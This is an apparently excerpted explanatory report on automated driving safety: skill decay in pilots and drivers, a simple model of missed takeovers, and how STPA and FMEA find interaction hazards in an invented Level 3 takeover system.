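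In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same pattern holds for pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator for about five hours and switched off various systems. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon alone.

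| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Hold altitude with one faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

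With the autopilot on, speed errors occurred in 4 of 48 attempts, so flying by hand was not clearly worse, but navigation was. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the beacon, which suggests they remembered how to use the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When the airspeed readings were false, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots went on to trigger four or more warnings.

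In 2010, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues studied airline pilots' manual handling and recent flying experience. They found some rustiness in manual control, though it led to few errors that mattered in operation. Casner and colleagues say their own results agree with these findings.

The 2014 experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Diagnosing a false airspeed reading may be harder than holding a course, however much a pilot practises. But the 1971 study followed people over time and found the same split. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* states as a general result that skill at mentally demanding tasks decays more than skill at mainly physical ones. Loss of skill is therefore a likely explanation, though not the only possible one.

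Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. (With 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.) Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so lost the skill. But a pilot whose mind wanders during the test may miss a turn through inattention, even if the skill is intact.

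One guess, by analogy with the pilots, is that a driver who uses automation for years would keep most of the ability to steer and brake but lose more of the ability to anticipate trouble. Drivers get more everyday practice than the pilots did, because Level 3 works only on some roads, but they have no co-pilot and may have only seconds to work out what is wrong.

### Drivers who never acquire the skill

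The standard example of lost skill in aviation is Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty airspeed reading caused the automation to hand control to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed among the contributing causes that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so strictly speaking they had never learned the skill they are said to have lost.

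New drivers may end up in the same position. In interviews for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, new drivers said that after they passed the test, their steering, gear-changing and road positioning kept improving and needed less and less attention. The researchers infer that these skills may not yet be automatic when training ends. They knew of no study that had measured this, so the inference rests on the drivers' own accounts. If it is right, a car that does much of the driving in those months takes away practice that new drivers still need.

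The simulator results are more relevant to new drivers than to experienced ones, because the participants were learners. In a second task, parallel parking, the teaching method outperformed blended help mainly when the car started at an angle the learners had not met before. Emergencies also tend to be unfamiliar. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result about manual control assumes thorough initial training and may not hold for pilots who get less.

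Automation might also protect new drivers, who crash often, while they learn. Nobody can yet weigh this benefit against any erosion of skill. The full report on the Munich project, *Einfluss zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung auf Fahrkompetenz und Fahrkompetenzerwerb*, notes that research on automation has mostly assumed an experienced driver.

### Watching and skill in one model

A driver has to notice a problem and then handle it, so inattention and lost skill multiply. A simple model is

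harm rate = E × (1 − m × q),

where E is the rate of events that need a driver, m is the chance that the driver notices in time, and q is the chance that a driver who has noticed acts well. The numbers below are invented. They compare an older system with a new one that needs the driver a tenth as often.

| | Events (E) | Notices (m) | Acts well (q) | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 14.5 |
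| New system, driver unchanged | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| New system, less skill | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| New system, less watching | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| New system, less of both | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6.0 |

Because m × q has fallen from 0.855 to 0.40 in the last row, harm falls by about 59 per cent instead of the 90 per cent an engineer might expect from the car's own record. To keep harm from rising, the new system would have to reduce events by a factor of at least 0.60/0.145, or about 4.1. If it only halved or even quartered them, harm would rise.

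Skill matters more when the driver is watching. Restoring q from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces harm by 40 per cent if m is 0.95, but only by 8 per cent if m is 0.50, because a driver who never notices the problem cannot use the skill. At Level 3, the user relies on the takeover request to notice the problem, so q matters a great deal if the system issues the request but hardly at all otherwise.

The model treats all events as equally difficult, but better automation will probably handle the easy ones first, and the harder ones left over would lower q even for a driver who has lost no skill. The model also treats a driver as either noticing an event or not, although a driver who notices late has less time to act well. And q combines lasting skill with the short-term effect of having just looked up from a screen, which practice may not change.

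Multiplying the average m by the average q can also give the wrong result. If m and q are both 0.9 for half of all drivers and both 0.1 for the other half, each average is 0.5, which implies that drivers handle 25 per cent of events. They would in fact handle 41 per cent. The model also leaves out emergency braking that works without the driver, and harm from drivers who intervene when they shouldn't.

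Finally, E affects q, because drivers get practice by handling events. If one trip in 5,000 requires the driver to take over, someone who makes two trips a day gets that practice about once every seven years.

### Remedies and what they cost

Airlines deal with this partly by making pilots fly by hand. The airline association IATA recommends regular manual flying in guidance cited in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The rules on inactivity also reflect the difference between kinds of skill. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months. Driving licences seldom have such a limit, and the lapsed driver in the TRL test still held a full licence after eight years.

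Meschtscherjakov suggests in scilog that cars could encourage manual driving with a game that awards points, for instance, for driving at night or in heavy rain. That would exercise judgement as well as steering, but it would also reward people for taking the wheel when driving is harder. He doubts that car drivers would accept requirements as readily as pilots do.

Requiring drivers to practise can also cause crashes. Suppose that automation halves motorway crashes over a given distance, from 100 to 50, and that drivers must cover a tenth of that distance by hand. Crashes then rise to 55, with 45 under automation and 10 under manual driving. Suppose also that practice raises the share of noticed events that drivers handle successfully from 0.80 to 0.90. If drivers notice half the events, the total falls only to about 51, still slightly more than the 50 without practice, even if all 45 crashes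 under automation came from failed takeovers. If they notice 95 per cent, it falls to about 37 on the same assumption. Required practice therefore reduces crashes only if drivers also notice when they need to take over.

Refresher training avoids most of that risk because a simulator can present the rare events safely. The evidence that it works is mixed. The 747 pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. They still recommend more frequent practice of the thinking tasks, and cite good evidence for computer-based simulators.

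*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* recommends that drivers practise takeovers repeatedly, among other measures, but its strategies come from interviews with pilots, not trials with drivers. The Salzburg group ran an experiment in which two groups practised takeovers, one of them then stopped, and both were tested after six weeks. It had not yet published the results when scilog interviewed Meschtscherjakov. Drivers in the pooled studies were faster at their second takeover, but this gives little indication of how long the benefit of practice lasts.

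Another option, at least for learners, is the teaching method of Srivastava and colleagues. The software estimates where help makes the most difference to a novice, guides the driver towards those situations and then reduces its help there. Drivers learned better than with ordinary blended help, and had roughly half as many collisions as in solo practice. Because the method needs the driver's hands on the wheel, it suits a training mode better than a Level 3 feature marketed as letting the user read.

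Within the domain of a Level 4 system, m and q drop out of the model, leaving only the chance that the car fails to reach a safe stop by itself. This removes the problem of the sudden handover but requires much harder engineering or a narrower domain. Drivers still lose practice. Someone whose car handles every motorway trip in good weather will still have to drive when it snows and the system will not engage, though they will at least know from the start of the trip that they are driving.

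## Finding interaction hazards before a crash

Most of the hazards described so far were discovered because a car crashed, drove into a flood or broke a traffic law. The interactions behind them were already in the design, and engineers could in principle have found some of them by studying the specifications. This requires a method that doesn't start from component failures. The best-known one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on Nancy Leveson's model of how accidents happen.

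### Safety as a matter of control

In Leveson's model, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. A *controller*, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using rules and a *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the process. If the process model is wrong, the controller can still take a dangerous action even when its rules are good and the equipment works.

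The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), the main guide to the method, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. These sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

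The cruise control on the exit ramp fits the same description. It had correct information about the empty lane and the set speed of 110 km/h, but none about the ramp. The driver's belief that the car was travelling at 70 km/h was out of date.

In this model, a broken part is one way to lose control, and a decision by an organisation can be another. When Uber reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, it changed how it controlled the risk of a missed pedestrian, and it had too little feedback about what the remaining operator was doing.

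### STPA on a Level 3 motorway system

STPA has four steps. The example is an invented Level 3 motorway system that complies with UN Regulation 157 and can change lanes. A full analysis would cover every command in the car, but this one covers only the takeover request.

In the first step, the engineers decide what they want to prevent. They list losses, then the hazards that could lead to them:

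- L-1: death or injury of people inside or outside the car
- L-2: damage to the car or other property
- H-1: the car comes too close to a vehicle, person or object (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: the car drifts out of its lane or off the road (L-1, L-2)
- H-3: the car stands still in a lane where traffic is moving (L-1, L-2)

Possible causes of a hazard, such as "inattentive user" or "blind camera", don't belong on this list, because naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint on the whole car, for example that the car must stay in its lane unless it is changing lanes on purpose.

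The second step is a diagram of who controls what. In words, it looks like this.

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The driving system, through software and limits on use; the user, through instructions | Logs, complaints, crash reports |
| User | The driving system, by switching it on or off; the vehicle, with the wheel and pedals | Displays, sounds, the view of the road, the feel of the car |
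| Driving system | The vehicle, by steering, braking and accelerating; the user, through takeover requests | Cameras, radar, a map, sensors in the wheel and pedals, a camera facing the user |

The vehicle and the road, including weather and other traffic, are at the bottom of the diagram as the process being controlled. The diagram shows which commands and feedback can pass between the parties, but doesn't assume that anyone obeys the commands.

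An analyst could call the takeover request feedback rather than a command, since the user can switch the system off. Leveson and Thomas say such choices rarely change the result, because the fourth step also covers bad feedback.

The diagram alone can reveal gaps. In this one, the user gets no feedback about how well the system can currently see the road, and the manufacturer gets no feedback about what users think a particular chime means.

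In the third step, the engineers examine four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late.

| Type | Unsafe control action (UCA) | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: the system issues no request when the car is leaving the conditions it can handle | H-1, H-2 |
| Given | UCA-2: the system issues a request while the car is halfway through a lane change | H-1, H-2 |
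| Wrong time | UCA-3: the system issues a request only two seconds before a point it can't drive past | H-1, H-2 |
| Wrong time | UCA-4: the system issues a request several minutes before such a point | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-5: the system ends the request before the user is steering | H-1, H-2 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-6: the system continues the request after the user has begun to drive | H-1 |

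UCA-4 can be hazardous even though it looks harmless, because a user may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and the car may then stop in its lane. In UCA-6, the continuing sound and vibration could mask a collision warning.

Each entry describes the actual situation on the road, regardless of what the software has calculated. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. For example, the minimal risk manoeuvre does little about UCA-1, because the ten seconds before it are counted from a request.

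### Two accidents without a failed part

In the fourth step, the engineers work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes, such as a broken part, a poor rule, an unsafe command from elsewhere or an incorrect model of the situation. They also look for correct commands that have no effect, such as a request that a user wearing noise-cancelling headphones doesn't hear.

One scenario for UCA-1 begins at roadworks where workers have removed the lane markings. The designers specified that the car should follow the vehicle ahead across such gaps. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for NHTSA, describes this as a common strategy. The vehicle ahead is a works lorry, which turns into the closed lane at 60 km/h. The system sees the lorry clearly and follows it smoothly. Its calculated error stays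 small, so it issues no request, and the user keeps reading. Then the lorry swings round a parked road roller, which appears 20 metres in front of the car. The car brakes fully after half a second and hits the roller at about 34 km/h.

The camera, radar and brakes all worked, and the software followed its specification. But the system inferred the path of its lane from the lorry, which was not following that lane.

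In one scenario for UCA-5, the system asks the user to take over in a long bend at 110 km/h. The user puts down the phone, grips the wheel and looks at the road. The sensors detect that the user is attentive, so the system ends the request and stops steering. The user used to own a Level 2 car that stopped chiming as soon as the driver touched the wheel but carried on steering. When the chime stops, they assume that this car is still steering too, and they wait.

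The UN rules don't require a sound at switch-off if an audible request came first, so this car makes none. The display shows the change, but the user is looking at the road, as the system requires. With nobody steering, the wheel returns towards the centre and the car runs straight on towards the next lane, where there is a lorry. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres, a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane crosses the line after about 41 metres, in less than a second and a half.

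Both controllers were wrong about who was driving. The system classified the user as driving because the user was attentive, and the user assumed the car was driving itself because it was quiet.

The design constraints follow from the unsafe actions and the scenarios:

- Where markings are missing, the system must check the path of the vehicle ahead against something independent of that vehicle, and issue a request if the two disagree.
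- The system must not start a request in the middle of a lane change unless waiting would be more dangerous.
- The system must keep steering until the user's own inputs show that they are driving.
- The user must be able to notice the end of steering support without looking down, even after an audible request.

Becker and colleagues suggest addressing the lorry problem by comparing the leading vehicle's path with surrounding landmarks. The third constraint needs more work because a careful user may hardly move the wheel on a straight road, and the engineers would have to decide what counts as driving in that case.

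### The same function in a failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works upwards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which engineers score each possible failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a priority between 1 and 125. Part of the result for the takeover request might look like this, with invented scores.

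| Component | Failure | Effect | Scores | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin camera | Image freezes | System registers a sleeping user as awake | 5 × 2 × 4 | 40 |
| Loudspeaker | No sound | User notices the request late | 4 × 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Request software | Program stops | No request | 5 × 1 × 3 | 15 |
| Front camera | No picture | Sudden request | 4 × 2 × 1 | 8 |

Neither STPA scenario included the frozen cabin camera, which is a serious problem. Engineers doing a thorough STPA should also find it in the fourth step, when they consider failed sensors, but with FMEA they find it by going through the list of parts. They also know they are finished when they reach the end of the list.

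The lorry and the silent handover don't appear in the table, because the table starts from failed components and neither case has one. To add "request ends too early" as a software failure, an engineer would first have to suspect the specification, which says the request should end at that moment. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, whereas the silent handover depends on the rule for ending requests, the missing sound, the user's previous car and the bend.

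The priority numbers can also be misleading. In the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues, a failure of the switch from automatic to manual braking and an attack that imitates a sensor both had the maximum severity. The failure scored 80, but the attack scored only 15 because the team judged it very unlikely.

### What published comparisons have found

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They cite talks at MIT workshops on the method, which are hard to check. Sulaman and colleagues note that people who helped develop STPA made many of the earlier comparisons. One comparison they review covers a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans. STPA produced 19 safety requirements for it that were missing from both official documents.

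Their own results were less favourable to STPA. They applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. Sulaman had already analysed the same system with STPA in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* and identified 14 inadequate control commands or events. The team found that the two methods gave similar results and took about the same time, although it estimated the time only afterwards. A different person carried out each analysis, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The system also interacts less with its user than one that hands over control, so there may be less for STPA to find.

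*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers examine how each function might fail.

*Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018) compares STPA with a safety expert's brainstorming on the lane-change function of a motorway system that the supplier Continental was developing. The expert produced six relevant requirements for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Three of the six matched requirements from STPA. The STPA analysis missed a ban on automated lane changes during a handover to the driver, and a requirement to watch for motorcycles that overtake between the lanes.

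STPA also identified requirements that the expert hadn't. For example, the car must not lose track of other vehicles during a lane change, which could happen if its own sideways movement disturbs the sensors. But many of the STPA requirements were abstract. One prohibited lane changes that traffic and road conditions don't allow, while the expert had written that the car must not block the corridor that drivers form for emergency vehicles. A programmer could meet the abstract requirement without considering emergency vehicles.

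| Analysis | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and colleagues | Lane changes on motorways | 12 hazards, 14 unsafe control actions, 41 requirements |
| Yang and colleagues | Level 3 highway pilot | 13 hazards, 24 control flows |
| Becker and colleagues | Level 3 lane keeping and lane changes | 4 hazards, 81 triggering events, 126 possible countermeasures |
| Sulaman | Forward collision avoidance | 14 inadequate control commands or events |

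These counts are a poor measure of quality. Yang and colleagues call the controller that plans manoeuvres the most critical one, but their count of 24 covers only the other two levels of control. Becker and colleagues combined STPA with other methods, and 22 of their 81 triggering events concern foreseeable misuse.

### Analysis across suppliers

STPA needs a diagram of the whole system, but a carmaker may buy the camera software from one company and the brakes from another, and these companies withhold information from one another. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) asked 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry, who had an average of 15 years of automotive experience, how much of the system a supplier gets to see.

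| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers don't share full technical details | 12 of 14 |
| A supplier of a subsystem doesn't receive the definition of the whole function | 12 of 14 |
| A supplier has information only about its own part | 11 of 14 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of scenarios | 8 of 14 |

A supplier in this position can't work out the hazards of the whole car, so it can't complete the first step. If it guesses how the other subsystems work, its analysis may not match the real car. Nouri and colleagues propose that the carmaker analyse the whole car and give its suppliers safety requirements. Each supplier would then start from those requirements and draw a diagram of only its own part. In their example, a supplier of camera software would model two elements instead of eight.

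The researchers showed the experts both versions without saying which was the original, and 11 of the 14 recommended the new one for such a supplier. This is good evidence that the new version suits how the companies work, but nobody in the study used it on a real product, so the study doesn't show whether it finds more hazards. It may also miss the hazards that matter most here. For example, if the supplier of the cabin camera defines "attentive" as looking at the road, and the supplier of the steering software takes it to mean "driving", each can meet its own requirements and the silent handover remains. Only the carmaker can notice the difference, and only by comparing the two definitions.

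### Objections to STPA

STPA gives no probabilities, so a manager with 41 requirements and money for 20 can't tell which to choose. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure rates make little sense for software and people, and that engineers can rank the results by the losses involved. Engineers can also estimate how often a scenario's circumstances occur, such as roadworks without markings behind a works lorry. Others add a rating afterwards. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and Wang, 2026) combines STPA with hazard analysis and risk assessment, the ISO 26262 procedure for rating how severe a hazard is, how often people face it and how well they can control it.

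The result also depends on the analyst. Becker's team listed 4 hazards and Yang's 13 for broadly similar systems, partly because teams divide hazards more or less finely. FMEA and brainstorming depend on the analyst too, and STPA at least leaves a table that a reviewer can check entry by entry. A manufacturer can also use two independent teams and estimate what both have missed. If they find *a* and *b* scenarios, with *c* in common, the total is roughly

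a × b / c.

Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40. Together they have found 32, so about 8 remain. This estimate assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true number is probably higher.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. That is plausible for the types, but it doesn't mean that an analyst will think of every situation in which an action is unsafe. Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that engineers could in theory cover every scenario by deriving scenarios from the control diagram, whereas those who start from a list can never know whether it is complete. But the analysis is at best complete for the system as drawn. If an analyst omits remote assistance from the diagram of a driverless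 taxi, they won't find the case in which a remote agent wrongly answers that a school bus has no active signals.

STPA takes considerable effort. A diagram with 24 commands gives 24 × 4 = 96 combinations of command and type of unsafe control action. At half an hour each, they would take 48 hours, not counting the loss scenarios. Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference in time between STPA and FMEA, though they compared them on only one system. Engineers can also start STPA before anyone has chosen the hardware, when the meaning of a chime is still easy to change.

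The most serious objection is that none of these studies measured crashes. They counted hazards and requirements, and a longer list doesn't necessarily make a safer car. Comparing manufacturers that use STPA with those that don't would hardly show whether STPA makes cars safer, because the companies differ in many other ways. A better test would be to give analysts the specification of a system that later crashed, without telling them about the crash. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases of this kind only STPA found the cause, but their handbook gives no details. For now, the main argument for STPA is the kinds of hazard it can describe, and it seems sensible to use it alongside FMEA and experienced people.

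### From scenarios to tests and a safety case

A loss scenario can be turned into a test plan with little extra work. For the works lorry, the engineers could vary the length of the gap in the markings, the angle at which the lorry turns off, the speed and the light. Five values of each make 5⁴ = 625 simulated runs, and the engineers can repeat the worst few on a test track. To pass, the car must meet the design constraint by issuing a request or stopping, however accurately it follows the lorry. Tests of separate functions lack this requirement for the whole vehicle.

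In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario has moved from the unknown hazards to the known ones. According to Nouri and colleagues, both that standard and UN Regulation 157 recommend STPA. Crash records can supply further scenarios. Becker's team used variables from US data on fatal crashes, which led it to consider a car following an erratic driver on a road without lane markings, and crosswinds that a camera can't detect. The team ran no simulations or tests. It warns that choosing a particular camera or radar may introduce new limits, and engineers would then have to repeat the analysis.

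The results then go into a *safety case*, which Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe as a structured argument that a system is sufficiently safe under stated assumptions. A small piece of one might read:

- Claim: a handover never leaves the moving car without a driver.
- Supporting claim: the system steers until the user does. Evidence: track tests of the silent handover.
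- Supporting claim: the car reaches a safe stop if the user doesn't respond. Evidence: tests of the minimal risk manoeuvre.
- Assumption: the system detects in time that it is leaving its operational design domain.

The lorry scenario directly challenges the assumption. A manufacturer has an interest in believing its own safety case, so the case is more convincing if someone has tried hard to find such challenges.

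### What happens after release

Engineers can attach a measurable indicator to each claim and check it in cars on the road, but some indicators are hard to obtain. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle at a pedestrian crossing, where the chance of missing a pedestrian matters most. The vehicle can't count the people it failed to detect, so engineers use substitutes, such as the perception software's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

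A manufacturer can use loss scenarios to decide what to record. For the silent handover, it could log how often nobody steers or brakes in the two seconds after the system stops steering. But such an indicator covers only a scenario that somebody has already thought of. To find others, the manufacturer needs less specific signals, such as hard braking, complaints, and takeovers that the car did not request.

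Analysts also have to break the data down by place and condition, because an interaction hazard tends to be concentrated where its contributing factors occur together, and a fleet-wide average can easily hide it. Suppose that a safety case allows one unanswered request in 10,000, and that the fleet makes 500,000 requests a year, so about 50 can go unanswered. At one interchange, which accounts for 100 requests a year, a noisy road surface drowns out the chime, and users fail to answer five times. The national total rises to about 55, which is well within ordinary variation, but the expected number at that interchange was only 0.01.

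Some of the most useful reports have come from outside the companies involved, such as the Austin school district's count of citations against Waymo and the post on a Ford owners' forum about the San Antonio crash.

Correcting one hazard can create another. Suppose Continental's expert persuades the engineers of the invented Level 3 system to ban automated lane changes during a handover. The rule is sensible because a user who grabs the wheel halfway through a lane change may steer the wrong way. A programmer implements it by blocking lane changes from the start of a takeover request until the user is driving.

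If the user never responds, that moment never comes. The car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre but can't change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, so it stops in a live lane (H-3). The ban passes its own test, and so does the minimal risk manoeuvre if engineers test it with the old software. In the school-bus recall, a new prediction method similarly made an older, previously harmless feature dangerous.

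The engineers therefore have to repeat part of the analysis before they release a correction. Links from each constraint back to its unsafe control action and hazard help them find the affected entries. But if they look only at the takeover request, they will miss this problem, because the new rule changes a different command. They have to go back to the control diagram, find everything that relies on a lane change, and check each item again for the four types of unsafe control action.
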